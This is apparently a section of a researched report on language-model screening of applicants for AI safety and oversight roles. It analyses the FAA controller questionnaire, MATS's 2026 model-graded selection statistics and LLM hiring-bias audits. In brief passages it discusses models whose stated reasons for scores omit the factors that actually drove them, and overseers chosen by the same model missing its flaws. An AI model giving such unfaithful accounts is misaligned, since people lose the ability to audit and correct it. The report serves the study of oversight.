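A hiring model needs competent human oversight, which EU law requires for such tools. Someone has to examine the rejections, notice when the model favors the wrong qualities, and change or stop it. If that person was hired through the same model or a similar one, the quality of oversight depends partly on the model's earlier choices. An overseer whom a model favored for trusting AI may see no problem with a shortlist of people who trust AI. Mao and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing loop of this kind, but they simulate the hiring and the board decisions separately, and their boards don't oversee the next round of hiring.

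Most of the people who install a screener were hired without it, so they can judge it from outside, but their share of the staff falls as the organization grows. The AI safety field grew so fast between 2022 and 2025 that newcomers must make up at least 64% of the 2025 total. If every employer had adopted the same screener in 2022, the people it had passed would have been a majority of the field within three years.

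Human hiring is circular too, since committees choose people who later sit on committees. But two organizations have different people on their committees, while they may use the same model to screen candidates. One competent overseer who was not selected by a similar model may be enough to break the circle, if that person sees the rejected applications and has the authority to stop the tool.

### The air traffic controllers' questionnaire

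In February 2014 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs about 14,000 air traffic controllers in the United States, changed the first test that most controller applicants had to pass. The new test was a questionnaire about their lives. The case shows what can happen when a safety-critical profession uses a weakly tested initial screen, although no language model was involved.

The FAA had long recruited from colleges that taught air traffic control under its Collegiate Training Initiative. Graduates who passed an aptitude test, the AT-SAT, could apply for jobs reserved for them. A score of 70 made them "qualified" and 85 "well-qualified". *While FAA Took Steps Intended To Improve Its Controller Hiring Process* (2017), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, describes why the agency changed this system. Internal reviews from 2007 onward had found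 possible barriers to women and minorities. In 2012 an outside firm identified such barriers at four of the seven decision points in hiring, including the aptitude test, and a second firm then recommended a single, centralized process.

The FAA told the auditors that diversity was an important reason for the new process but not the primary one, and that better selection tools mattered equally. *FAA Reaches $68.8 Million Settlement in DEI-Related Hiring Lawsuit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that government lawyers later argued that AT-SAT screened poorly because more than 95% of applicants passed. But a test with a high pass rate can still be useful, because an employer can rank people by score. The FAA's own researchers had found that AT-SAT predicted performance in training and on the job.

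The FAA's questionnaire had 62 questions. Applicants without controller experience, including graduates who had already passed AT-SAT, had to pass it before they could take the aptitude test. The FAA announced the change in December 2013 and began using the new process a little over a month later.

Most public information about the scoring comes from the people who sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2021) sets out their allegations, which the judge had to assume were true when ruling on the government's motion to dismiss. Applicants allegedly got 15 points, the most available for any question, if their lowest high-school grade was in science, and 10 points if they hadn't worked in the previous three years. A pilot's certificate earned two points and a control tower operator rating earned none, although earlier research had linked both to success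 in training. About 4,000 graduates of the college program took the questionnaire in 2014, and the plaintiffs say fewer than 14% passed.

#### How the FAA validated it

The plaintiffs also allege that the FAA never validated the questionnaire. Its researchers had studied similar ones. Dean and Broach (2012), in *Development, Validation, and Fairness of a Biographical Data Questionnaire*, built a forerunner from two older questionnaires, using data on serving controllers. They treated each of the 1,435 possible answers as a separate item and looked for those that correlated with ratings of job performance. An 80-question version correlated with those ratings at 0.59, which is very high for a selection test.

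That figure may be too high, because Dean and Broach measured it on 260 controllers who were among the people they had used to choose the answers. With 1,435 possible answers and a few hundred controllers, some answers will correlate with performance by chance. Dean and Broach argued that their method, which repeatedly resampled the same data, made a separate test group unnecessary. But questionnaires of this kind typically correlate with performance at 0.3 to 0.4 when researchers check them on new people.

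This method may also explain the strange scoring, because it gives points for any answer that good controllers happened to give, whether or not anyone can explain why that answer should matter. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because some of the 2014 questionnaire's questions came from the forerunner and others from older FAA questionnaires.

In October 2014, eight months after the new process began, FAA researchers published a less favorable study, *Using Biodata to Select Air Traffic Controllers* (Pierce, Broach and colleagues, 2014). They followed 2,662 trainees who had entered the FAA's academy between 2007 and 2011, and checked whether facts such as school grades, degrees and pilot certificates improved predictions based on age and AT-SAT scores. A top grade in mathematics and a pilot's certificate improved predictions for trainees at the centers that handle aircraft between airports,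 but none of the facts did so for trainees at airport facilities. They called the evidence for selecting controllers on these facts "weak".

They didn't test the 2014 questionnaire itself, but they pointed out that the FAA's research institute had studied biographical questions only as a supplement to aptitude scores, never as a first screen before any other assessment. The FAA used the questions as a first screen even though its evidence, which was limited, only covered their use as a supplement.

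The agency revised the questionnaire for its March 2015 recruitment round after trying it on more than 1,700 certified controllers. The inspector general's auditors didn't assess its validity and noted that nobody would know how well it worked until the new hires became fully certified, which could take several years.

#### Leaked answers, abolition and the lawsuit

Dean and Broach warned in 2012 that applicants shared information about the selection process in online forums and would probably give whatever answers they thought the FAA wanted. The questionnaire then became a take-home test. FLYING's *FAA Accused of Helping ATC Applicants Cheat* describes a Fox report that people inside the agency might have supplied applicants with answers. The FAA responded that the questionnaire was a small part of the hiring process, but this is a poor defense because applicants had to pass it to go any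 further. AVweb's *Cheating Allegations Surround ATC Hiring Process* reports that members of Congress and aviation groups, including the controllers' union, called for an investigation. The claim that people inside the agency supplied answers rests on press reports, not an official finding.

In July 2016, Congress barred the FAA from using the questionnaire for experienced controllers, eligible veterans and recommended graduates of the college program, and it gave people in these groups who had failed it in 2014 a chance to reapply. Ryan reports that the FAA had dropped the questionnaire altogether by 2018. A new aptitude test replaced AT-SAT in November 2016, and the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General later found that the FAA had taken steps to validate this test but lacked a plan to evaluate it.

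Andrew Brigida, a graduate who had scored 100% on AT-SAT but failed the questionnaire, sued in December 2015. He alleged that the FAA had violated federal employment law by changing its hiring to favor African American applicants over others. The FAA denies wrongdoing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brigida v. United States Department of Transportation* describes the case's transfer from Arizona to Washington, D.C., several rewritten complaints and a failed first attempt to represent other applicants. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order Granting Plaintiffs Motion for Class Certification* (2022) allowed Brigida and another graduate to sue on behalf of non-African American graduates who had passed the aptitude test but failed the questionnaire.

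On November 30, 2026, both sides told the court that they had reached a settlement and expected to sign it within seven days. Ryan says the filing gives no amount, but the New York Post reported a draft worth $68.8 million, with at least $57 million for more than 1,000 plaintiffs. If the judge approves the settlement, the case will end without a ruling on whether the questionnaire was valid or discriminatory.

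#### How far the comparison goes

Some of this applies to model screening. An employer that screens résumés before offering a work trial is using weak evidence to decide which applicants can provide stronger evidence. A score that predicts performance among current staff may not work as a first screen for applicants. A trained classifier can reward any feature that happened to correlate with success, much as the FAA gave points for bad science grades. The FAA also needed years to learn how its hires turned out, as would anyone hiring safety researchers.

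But the case is poor evidence for the independence argument. The documented complaints concern able people whom the FAA turned away, not controllers who all missed the same danger. The FAA also told the auditors that graduates of the college program made up 58% of new hires in 2014 and 2015, up from 53% over the previous ten years, so the program wasn't shut out. The lawsuit is about intentional racial discrimination, not a preference that nobody chose. A language model also reads free text and has no fixed table of points for a court to examine.

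The FAA also had a safeguard that most employers in AI safety lack. Its hires train for two to three years on average, and many fail. Of the trainees Pierce and colleagues followed, about 24% at the centers and 19% at airport facilities were unsuccessful. A bad screen could waste the FAA's money and turn away good applicants, but training would catch many of the weak ones it let through. Someone hired to evaluate AI systems, by contrast, may be reading important transcripts within weeks.

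### Human networks also produce uniform teams

Defenders of model screening can reply that hiring through personal networks can also give a team a shared blind spot. Small AI safety organizations hire largely through people they know, and many newcomers pass through a few fellowships, so those who recommend candidates often know the same people and have read the same arguments. A screener that reads applications from strangers might even make the team more varied.

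This reply is good, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hiring through acquaintances suggests that people in the field think alike, but it doesn't show that they miss the same flaws. It also matters whether people think alike across organizations or only within each one. If one team's network favors theorists and another's favors engineers, each team may catch flaws the other misses, and a screener that both use could remove that difference. But in a field this small, the two networks may overlap so much that there is little difference to remove.

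Employers can also try to restore variety after hiring by giving reviewers different methods, having them record their findings before they confer, and assigning one person to argue that the system is unsafe. Mao and colleagues' simulation offers some support for this, since the same GPT-4o approved from 15% to 87% of flawed proposals depending on the attitude it was told to adopt. People may not change as readily. Someone assigned to play the skeptic may look less hard than someone who expects to find a fault, and training can cover only the blind spots that the trainers know about. Hiring one reviewer through a different route avoids these problems, and in the worked example it cut the team's misses from 10% to 2%.

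### Empty posts

An unfilled oversight post is also a risk. In the example, five reviewers with the same blind spot miss 10% of flaws, which is more than five independent reviewers would miss but half of what one reviewer misses alone. If nobody reviews the system, every flaw gets through. An employer that refuses to use a screener and then can't fill its posts may end up less safe than one that hires a uniform team.

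Air traffic control has had a long staffing shortage. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the FAA had 13,164 controllers at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, about 6% fewer than in 2015, while flights rose by about 10% between 2015 and 2024. That is roughly 17% more flights per controller. GAO attributes the reduced hiring and higher attrition to lapses in government funding and the pandemic, not to the questionnaire. The FAA did miss its hiring targets in the questionnaire's first two years, by 14% and then 24%, but it blamed several problems, including the closure of its academy for much of 2013.

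Most specialist jobs in AI safety stay unfilled because experienced candidates are scarce and employers are wary of a bad hire, not because employers read applications slowly. Screening with a model doesn't increase the number of senior researchers.

The reply is stronger for human raters, because companies recruit too many of them for anyone to read every application carefully. To avoid choosing raters with shared preferences, a company could divide the applicants among several unrelated models and some human readers. But it would then be holding applicants for the same job to different standards, and the division would help only if the screeners favor different kinds of people.

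## How one AI safety fellowship used model screening in 2026

In the middle view of model screening, the model only removes applications that are clearly too weak, and people choose among the rest. MATS gave models this task and a larger one when it selected its summer 2026 fellows. An analysis of that round is the closest thing to direct evidence on how model screening works for future AI safety researchers.

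The main argument for the middle view is that some decisions are easier than others. Most application readers would agree that an applicant with no relevant training will struggle in a research job, but they often disagree about which of two good applicants is better. Supporters would use models only for the easy decisions and leave the rest to people who know what the job needs and can read 200 applications more carefully than 2,000.

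A small cut also limits the harm that a biased model can do. Suppose half the applicants are skeptical of AI systems and the model wrongly marks skeptics down. If it removes 10% of the pool, and everyone it removes is a skeptic, skeptics will still make up about 44% of those who remain. If it removes half the pool, it could remove every skeptic. The worry about shared blind spots therefore matters little when a model removes very few people, but applies fully when it removes most of them.

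Organizations are tempted to screen out a large share of applicants. AAMC's *AI will now read your medical school application* describes how the Zucker School of Medicine used an AI tool to reduce 5,000 applications to between 1,500 and 2,000 before its committee reviewed them. The 60% to 70% of applicants removed were probably not all clearly weak.

The disagreement among Purdue's three models about weak statements does no harm here as long as all three put the statement below the cut-off. A cautious employer could set the cut-off low and have a person read any application that only some of the models put below it. Aggarwal and colleagues plan to test whether more calibration examples of weak statements would help.

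### The summer 2026 process

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Under the older process described in *Apply to MATS 8.0*, each mentor reviewed applications independently. MATS 10.0, the summer 2026 cohort, was the first with a fully central review. MATS also shortened the application form, so graders had less information about each applicant. Most people could finish the new form in one to two hours, according to *Applying to MATS* (2026).

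Most of what outsiders know about the central review comes from MATS (2026), a collection of 31 short analyses dated May 10, 2026. The analyses are not on MATS's website, and their mentions of "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md suggest that somebody produced them with an AI coding tool. Their written conclusions contradict their tables in several places, so it is safer to rely on the tables. MATS's public description of the cohort, *Summer 2026*, mentions interviews, work tests, coding assessments and writing samples, but not grading by language models.

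In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or technical governance. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum bar. In the second stage, a model graded the remaining applications against rubrics and combined the grades into a composite score. In the third stage, applicants chose "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors reviewed the applicants to their streams and ranked those they wanted.

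MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first model screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

About 600 people advanced on the composite. More reached the mentors, probably because some came through other tracks or special routes. Other analyses in the collection have counts above 804 because they use a different definition of the stage.

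Only the first screen, which removed about 10% of applicants, fits the middle view. The second stage removed a further 54%, with the model ranking applicants and MATS taking those at the top. A biased composite score at that stage could have removed nearly everyone of a particular type before a mentor saw them, while bias in the first screen could have done only limited damage to the mix of people.

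For the empirical track, which attracted three-quarters of applicants, the formula was:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Composite scores range from 0 to 4. Before applying the formula, MATS multiplied the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

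The multiplier affects the composite considerably. An applicant with a grade of 3 for research, machine-learning engineering and soft skills, 4 for software engineering and 2 for mathematics has a composite of 3.04 with directly relevant experience. With distant experience, the composite falls to 2.44, about the average among people who reached the mentors. An experienced researcher from another field could lose a clear lead this way, and such people may be the most likely to notice what a team of AI specialists overlooks.

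MATS set the weights by its own judgment. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that when weights were fitted to the mentors' actual choices, machine-learning engineering received zero weight, although it makes up half of technical execution. The fitted weights predicted the choices slightly better than the original ones (AUC 0.71 versus 0.67), but the margins of error overlap widely.

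### How well the composite predicted mentors' choices

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that, among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, the composite score predicted whom the mentors would rank, with an AUC of 0.82. Among the 791 applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.68.

The gap arises because the composite helped decide which applicants the mentors could rank. An AUC compares ranked applicants with unranked ones, and 892 of the 1,536 unranked applicants in the larger pool never reached the mentors, mostly because their composites were low. These 892 account for 58% of the comparisons. The two published figures imply that ranked applicants outscored them about 93% of the time. That is expected when the score helps determine who reaches the mentors, and it provides no evidence that mentors would have turned the 892 down.

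The 0.68 figure is less misleading but probably too low, because of range restriction. If mentors had read every application, the AUC might well have fallen between the two figures. Nobody can calculate it because there is no record of what would have happened to the applicants the screen removed, which is known as the selective-labels problem.

The policy tracks used a different rubric, which replaced technical execution with analytical communication. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports AUCs of 0.71 for policy and strategy and 0.75 for technical governance. Both AUCs cover the whole pool, so they are subject to the same inflation. They are also based on only 30 and 25 ranked applicants, respectively.

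The results for each fifth of the empirical pool are more informative than a single AUC.

| Composite score | Applicants | Reached the mentors | Ranked | Ranked, as a share of those who reached the mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Third | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

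The composite was clearly informative. Mentors ranked applicants from the highest fifth about five times as often as those from the lowest, even among those who passed the gate. But 22 of the 147 applicants they ranked came from the bottom three-fifths, and only about a quarter of the applicants in those fifths reached a mentor. If the other 750 had been as promising as those who did, mentors would have ranked roughly 60 more people. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since applicants who got through with low composites usually had something else in their favor, but losing even a third that many would be noticeable for a program with 126 offers to make.

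The middle view also depends on there being a group of applicants so weak that nobody would miss them. MATS's analysis identifies such a group among applicants who had already reached the mentors, and recommends a hard floor at about the 30th to 40th percentile of their scores. The table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* doesn't support this. Mentors ranked 19%, 7%, 30% and 2% of applicants in the bottom four tenths, from lowest to highest. They ranked a larger share of the third-lowest tenth than of the sixth, seventh or eighth. A floor at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked applicants, or about one in four.

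Each tenth contains only about 60 people, so the individual rates are unreliable. Some of the low scorers had come through special routes and were probably stronger than their composites suggested, but a hard floor would still have removed them. An employer should plot its own results like this before choosing a cut-off, because a score with a respectable AUC may not have a natural floor.

The composite also did not closely match the order in which mentors ranked people. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports correlations between the two from −0.60 to +0.88 across 25 streams, with a median of +0.20. Most of these streams ranked ten people or fewer, so chance explains much of the spread, but the work also requires different skills in different streams. MATS found that streams working on the control and oversight of AI systems favored software engineering and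 soft skills, while streams that study models' internal workings favored mathematics and research skills. In streams that evaluate models' capabilities, candidates with higher soft-skills grades were slightly less likely to be selected. No single formula can suit all of these streams well, which is a good reason to leave the final choice to people who know the work.

### Recommendations for each stream

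The first-stage model also labeled applicants for individual streams as "strong advance", "lean advance", "lean reject" or "strong reject". The labels were advisory. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares the labels with the mentors' decisions for 9,143 pairs of an applicant and a stream they applied to.

| Model's label | Pairs | Ranked by the stream | Share ranked |
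|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean or strong reject | 803 | 6 | 0.7% |
| All pairs | 9,143 | 257 | 2.8% |

MATS reports a recall of 97.7%, since the model had recommended advancing 251 of the 257 pairs that ended in a ranking. However, the model advanced 91% of all pairs, so advancing the same number at random would have given a recall of 91%. Precision was 3.0%, only slightly above the 2.8% that mentors would have had by reading everyone.

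The low precision mostly reflects how few applicants mentors ranked. A stream received about 200 applications on average and ranked five or six people, so a screen that passed 91% of them could not have had a precision above 3.1%. The rejections were still informative, because mentors ranked only six of the 803 pairs the model rejected, compared with about 23 expected if those pairs had been chosen at random. The main weakness was that the labels saved mentors little work, since trusting every rejection would have cut their reading by only 9%.

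The distinction between "strong" and "lean" was more useful. The strong recommendations covered 23% of pairs and 47% of the eventual rankings. A mentor could sensibly use them to decide whose application to read first, but one who read only those applications would have missed more than half of the people mentors eventually chose. Together, the labels have an AUC of about 0.64, close to the composite's 0.68.

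The model's rejections were also concentrated in a few streams. Four of the 46 streams accounted for more than half of all rejections, and seven had none. Overall recall is therefore a poor guide to how well the labels worked for any particular mentor.

Mentors saw the labels when they reviewed applications, so even the modest agreement in the table may partly reflect the model's influence on their decisions. A mentor with 200 applications may skip those labeled "lean reject" or read them less carefully. MATS could have tested this by hiding all the labels from some mentors or a random share of the labels from every mentor.

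### People who got past a failed screen

Mentors ranked a few applicants who had failed the model-graded stage. These applicants' results are the only direct check on the model's rejections, though the applicants are far from a random sample.

One such group was people who had already trained under a MATS mentor with a separate selection process. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* counts 23 of them in the main applicant pool. The model-graded stage passed nine and failed 14. Mentors ranked five of the nine who passed and eight of the 14 who failed, so those who failed did about as well as those who passed. The 14 had an average composite score of 2.12, below the 2.46 average for people who reached the mentors, so failing them was consistent with the model's own standards.

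Using the model would be indefensible if it were wrong about eight in every 14 people it rejected, but these 14 are a special case because a mentor had already seen them work. The mentor may have known about abilities that don't show in a written application, or may have preferred familiar people. The analysis doesn't show which, and its reasoning is circular because it treats the model as correct on the grounds that the 14 fell below the model's own bar.

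The case shows the value of letting trusted colleagues bring back a candidate whom the model rejected. But this helps only candidates with connections, and defenders of model screening most want it to help people without any.

Through one of two other routes, MATS advanced 14 people who had scored in the top tenth on a coding test, and mentors ranked five of them (36%). The analysis compares them with the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally, none of whom a mentor ranked. But that group's average composite score was 0.06 out of 4, which looks more like missing data than a real assessment. The fairer comparison is with all empirical applicants at that stage, of whom mentors ranked 19%. With only 14 people in the coding-test group, the difference could be due to chance.

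MATS also advanced people whose composite scores were too low but whom the model had recommended for a particular stream. Excluding the mentor who used a separate process, this route added 118 people, and mentors ranked 13 of them (11%, compared with 19% overall). For an employer worried about losing good candidates, reading 118 extra applications to find 13 such people may be well worth it.

According to the analysis, mentors ranked none of the 892 empirical applicants who failed to advance by any route. But mentors saw almost none of these applicants, so this is not evidence that the rejections were right. Having someone read a random sample of their applications would have been a much better test.

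### Evidence about later performance

A mentor's ranking shows whom the mentor wanted to work with, which may differ from who turned out to be good at the work. MATS had no performance ratings for the 2026 cohort when it did the analysis, because the program had only just begun, but it had one outside measure.

Mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI who ran a joint stream gave some applicants a five-hour research-engineering test, which they had designed independently of the MATS rubric. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the test score among the 87 people who completed the test (95% interval −0.17 to 0.26), which is consistent with no relationship.

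Selection weakens this null result, because the 87 had already passed the composite gate and then been chosen for the test, so their composite scores were unusually similar. If scores in the full applicant pool varied twice as much, the usual correction would raise the estimated correlation only to about 0.10, but the top of the interval to about 0.47. The test also measured engineering, while half of the composite is research skill. But the engineering grades alone did little better, with correlations of 0.15 for software engineering and 0.05 for machine-learning engineering.

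In three earlier cohorts, MATS found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who would be admitted, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. Like the coding test, the composite has been shown to predict selection, but it has not yet been shown to predict performance.

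In earlier cohorts, mentors' ratings of fellows would have been hard for anyone to predict from applications. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses test scores, education, reviewers' grades and other application information to predict mentors' ratings of fellows during the program. This information explained 8% of the variance in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in cohort 8.0 and 26% in cohort 9.0, with between 55 and 67 fellows in each.

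Those percentages are too high, because a statistical model with many predictors and few people will always fit some of the noise. Judging by the list of features, there were five predictors in cohort 7.0 and nine in the later ones. With nine predictors and 55 fellows, random numbers would explain about 17% of the variance on average. The standard correction reduces the three results to roughly zero, 24% and 12%. But the samples include only people good enough to be admitted, which hides some of an application's predictive value.

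The ratings are also a crude measure. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but the four scores mostly rose and fell together. Mentors seem to have formed a general impression of each fellow and applied it to all four scores. None of the scores directly measures whether a person notices faults in an AI system's work.

MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* comes closer to comparing a model's reading of applications with a human's. A language model reread applications from cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 and sorted each applicant's skills into "familiar", "applied" and "expert". The number of skills in each tier explained 5% of the variance in mentors' ratings for cohort 8.0 and 6% for 9.0, while human reviewers' grades explained 16% and 18%. Three random predictors would explain about 4% and 5% in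 samples of this size (86 and 59), so the model's counts had almost no predictive value on their own.

MATS rightly calls this comparison unfair to the 2026 process, which added much more detailed grades to the tiers. Nobody had applied the full rubric to the older applications. Doing so would be the most useful next step, because MATS already has the applications and the ratings and could learn within days whether the model's grades predict anything about a fellow's work.

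According to the analysis, an application can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". This is very close to the middle view. The claim about ranking is plausible, since nothing predicted the ratings strongly. But the claim about identifying people who are unlikely to succeed goes beyond the data, which include only admitted fellows and so can't show whether people or models can pick out the applicants who would have failed.

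### References, views on AI risk and AI-written text

Mentors also seem to have relied on evidence outside the composite. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* finds that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who listed a reference from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those who didn't. Part of this gap is artificial, because the second group includes 412 people with no recorded reference, many of whom had probably dropped out early. Mentors ranked 8.9% of applicants who had at least one reference but none from an AI safety organization.

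A large gap remains, probably both because people who have already worked in the field are better prepared and because mentors trust names they know. Whatever the reason, a newcomer who passes the model screen is still at a disadvantage when people make the choice. Under the middle view, personal networks therefore still influence selection, but at a later stage.

For another question, applicants put AI risks in order of priority. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 3.8% of the applicants with scores in the bottom fifth and 15.1% of those with scores in the top fifth. The scores predicted whether mentors ranked an applicant with an AUC of 0.65. The number of AI safety courses and programs applicants listed had almost no predictive value.

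MATS says openly that it looks for people committed to its mission, and in its analysis it recommends keeping the question because it is effective and takes few resources. But applicants score higher the more closely they agree with one particular list, so a thoughtful applicant who disagrees with it gets the same low mark as one who has never considered the subject. If a field selects people who rank the risks in the same order, it may end up with too few who worry about the ones near the bottom. This would be true whether a person or a model marked the answers. Grading applicants on how well they defend their ranking would exclude fewer dissenters.

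MATS also ran written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants whose text it could analyze. Mentors ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose explanation of the risk ordering was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation was judged human-written. The flagged group also had slightly lower composites. These results show no sign of self-preference, a model's tendency to favor text like its own, but they can't rule it out because the flagged answers may have been worse.

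Pangram makes mistakes, which may be especially likely to harm people who write in a second language and use AI to correct their English. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* now tells applicants not to use language models to write any part of the application unless a test or form allows it, and that breaking this rule may disqualify them. Applicants could fairly ask MATS to be equally open about using models to grade their writing.

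Cheating on tests is a more serious problem for the middle view, because people at later stages rely on the scores. Some streams used a "research taste" test, in which applicants assessed a fictional research problem. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 people who took it for misusing AI tools. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the flagged applicants averaged 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 averaged by the top tier of unflagged candidates. Mentors ranked three of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55 in the top tier, so the flags seem to have worked. But the scores alone would have put the flagged applicants among the best candidates, and nobody knows how many others cheated without being caught.

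Despite this, the test looks promising. It predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite did for the same people, and its scores were almost uncorrelated with the composite, so using both should improve prediction. Adding the first part of the test raised the AUC by 0.05, though the margin of error just includes zero.

### Later cohorts

Later rounds relied more on tests that everyone in the empirical track takes. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by a successful applicant to the autumn 2026 cohort, describes an initial application that seemed to be a basic filter. The applicant then took a research-taste test and a new coding test, each about 90 minutes long, before writing essays for individual streams and having an interview. The coding test involved writing evaluations of language models' outputs, which is much closer to oversight work than a standard programming puzzle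 is. The applicant did badly on it and still got a place, so at least in this case MATS did not treat the score as a strict cutoff.

MATS added a 20-minute reasoning test to the first stage for the winter 2027 cohort. It also describes a coding assessment that takes three to five hours. Applicants to the empirical track complete one or two standardized assessments before they choose streams. Mentors then rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and a matching process uses both rankings to decide the offers.

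These changes fit the evidence from the summer round, where grades based on written applications predicted mentors' choices only moderately and nobody had shown that the grades predicted good work. The changes also take more of applicants' time and make cheating with AI more rewarding. MATS doesn't mention model grading in its public descriptions of the two later cohorts, so applicants can't tell whether a person or a language model decides who gets to take the tests.

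## Whether anyone can tell what the model rewards

MATS could announce that a language model grades written applications and publish the rubric and weights. Applicants would then know what MATS had asked the model to reward, but not what it actually rewards, and MATS might not know either.

An employer may keep its criteria secret, but even the vendor may not know how its model weighs one qualification against another, because nobody programmed the weighting. Publishing a rubric reveals the employer's criteria but not how the model applies them, and it makes the rubric easier to game. The model's stated reasons for a score may also omit factors that affected it, so finding out how the model scores candidates takes experiments.

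### Why a written rubric is not enough

A model that follows a rubric has to recognize each item in the text and decide how much it counts. Some of the models that Roy and colleagues tested often overlooked missing qualifications. The models also gave a job's requirements unequal weights. With scores out of 100, the weights differed significantly in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model. Unequal weights may be sensible, since some requirements matter more than others, but the employer didn't choose these weights and can't find them in the rubric.

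MATS's composite formula avoided part of this problem, but it sets only how much each grade counts. When grading research skills, the model could still favor a year at a famous laboratory over an original project, and no one could tell from the formula.

Companies that run screening tools may have to experiment on their own models. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, studied Gemini 2.0 Flash, which a large freelance marketplace uses. All five researchers work at one such marketplace, Malt. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers covering every combination of skills, experience, reputation, daily rate and other features. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and asked the model to score the chance of hiring that developer from 0 to 10. Because the features varied independently, they could estimate the effect of each.

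| Change to a strong, well-matched profile | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No history on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the client wants someone on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Woman's name or Arabic man's name | About 0 |

A simple weighted sum of the features explained 90% of the variation in scores, so the model's criteria were fairly stable, but some were surprising. For example, it marked down freelancers with low rates as possibly inexperienced, although nobody had told it to and many clients would presumably be glad to pay less.

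The near-zero averages for names also hid small differences in standards. The model penalized men with Arabic names less than other men for lacking experience, but more for having no history on the platform. These differences were all below a tenth of a point, but an audit that reports only an average gap could miss larger ones.

### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest way to find a hidden criterion is a counterfactual audit, in which the auditor changes one feature of an application, holds the rest fixed and compares the decisions. Economists have long tested human employers this way, by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

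Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of such applications and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. Only pairs with different answers show a preference. GPT-3.5 invited the candidate with the White-sounding name and rejected the one with the Black-sounding name in 953 pairs, and did the opposite in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers would have divided about evenly, and a division this uneven is almost impossible by chance.

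None of the 13 newer models significantly favored White-sounding names, and nine favored Black-sounding ones, by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5 also favored men, while most newer models favored women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for race or gender. An audit result therefore applies only to the version tested, and an employer needs a new audit when its vendor changes the model.

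A model is easier to audit than a person. A recruiter would soon notice the same résumé arriving under different names, and couldn't make 48,000 decisions for a test. But an audit shows only the effects of the features the auditors chose to vary, under the conditions they chose to test.

### Bias that appears in a realistic prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the conditions of a test can decide its result. They changed the names on real information technology résumés to signal race and gender, then asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the gaps by race and gender were close to zero.

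The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points, and Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Averaged over the four instructions, the largest gap in any test was about 12 points. Every gap that the added context produced favored Black or female candidates. Meta's language about diversity doesn't seem to be the cause, since removing it left gaps of similar size.

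Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing names wasn't enough either, because models favored anonymous résumés that mentioned an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those that mentioned Georgetown or Emory.

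#### Reasons that leave out what mattered

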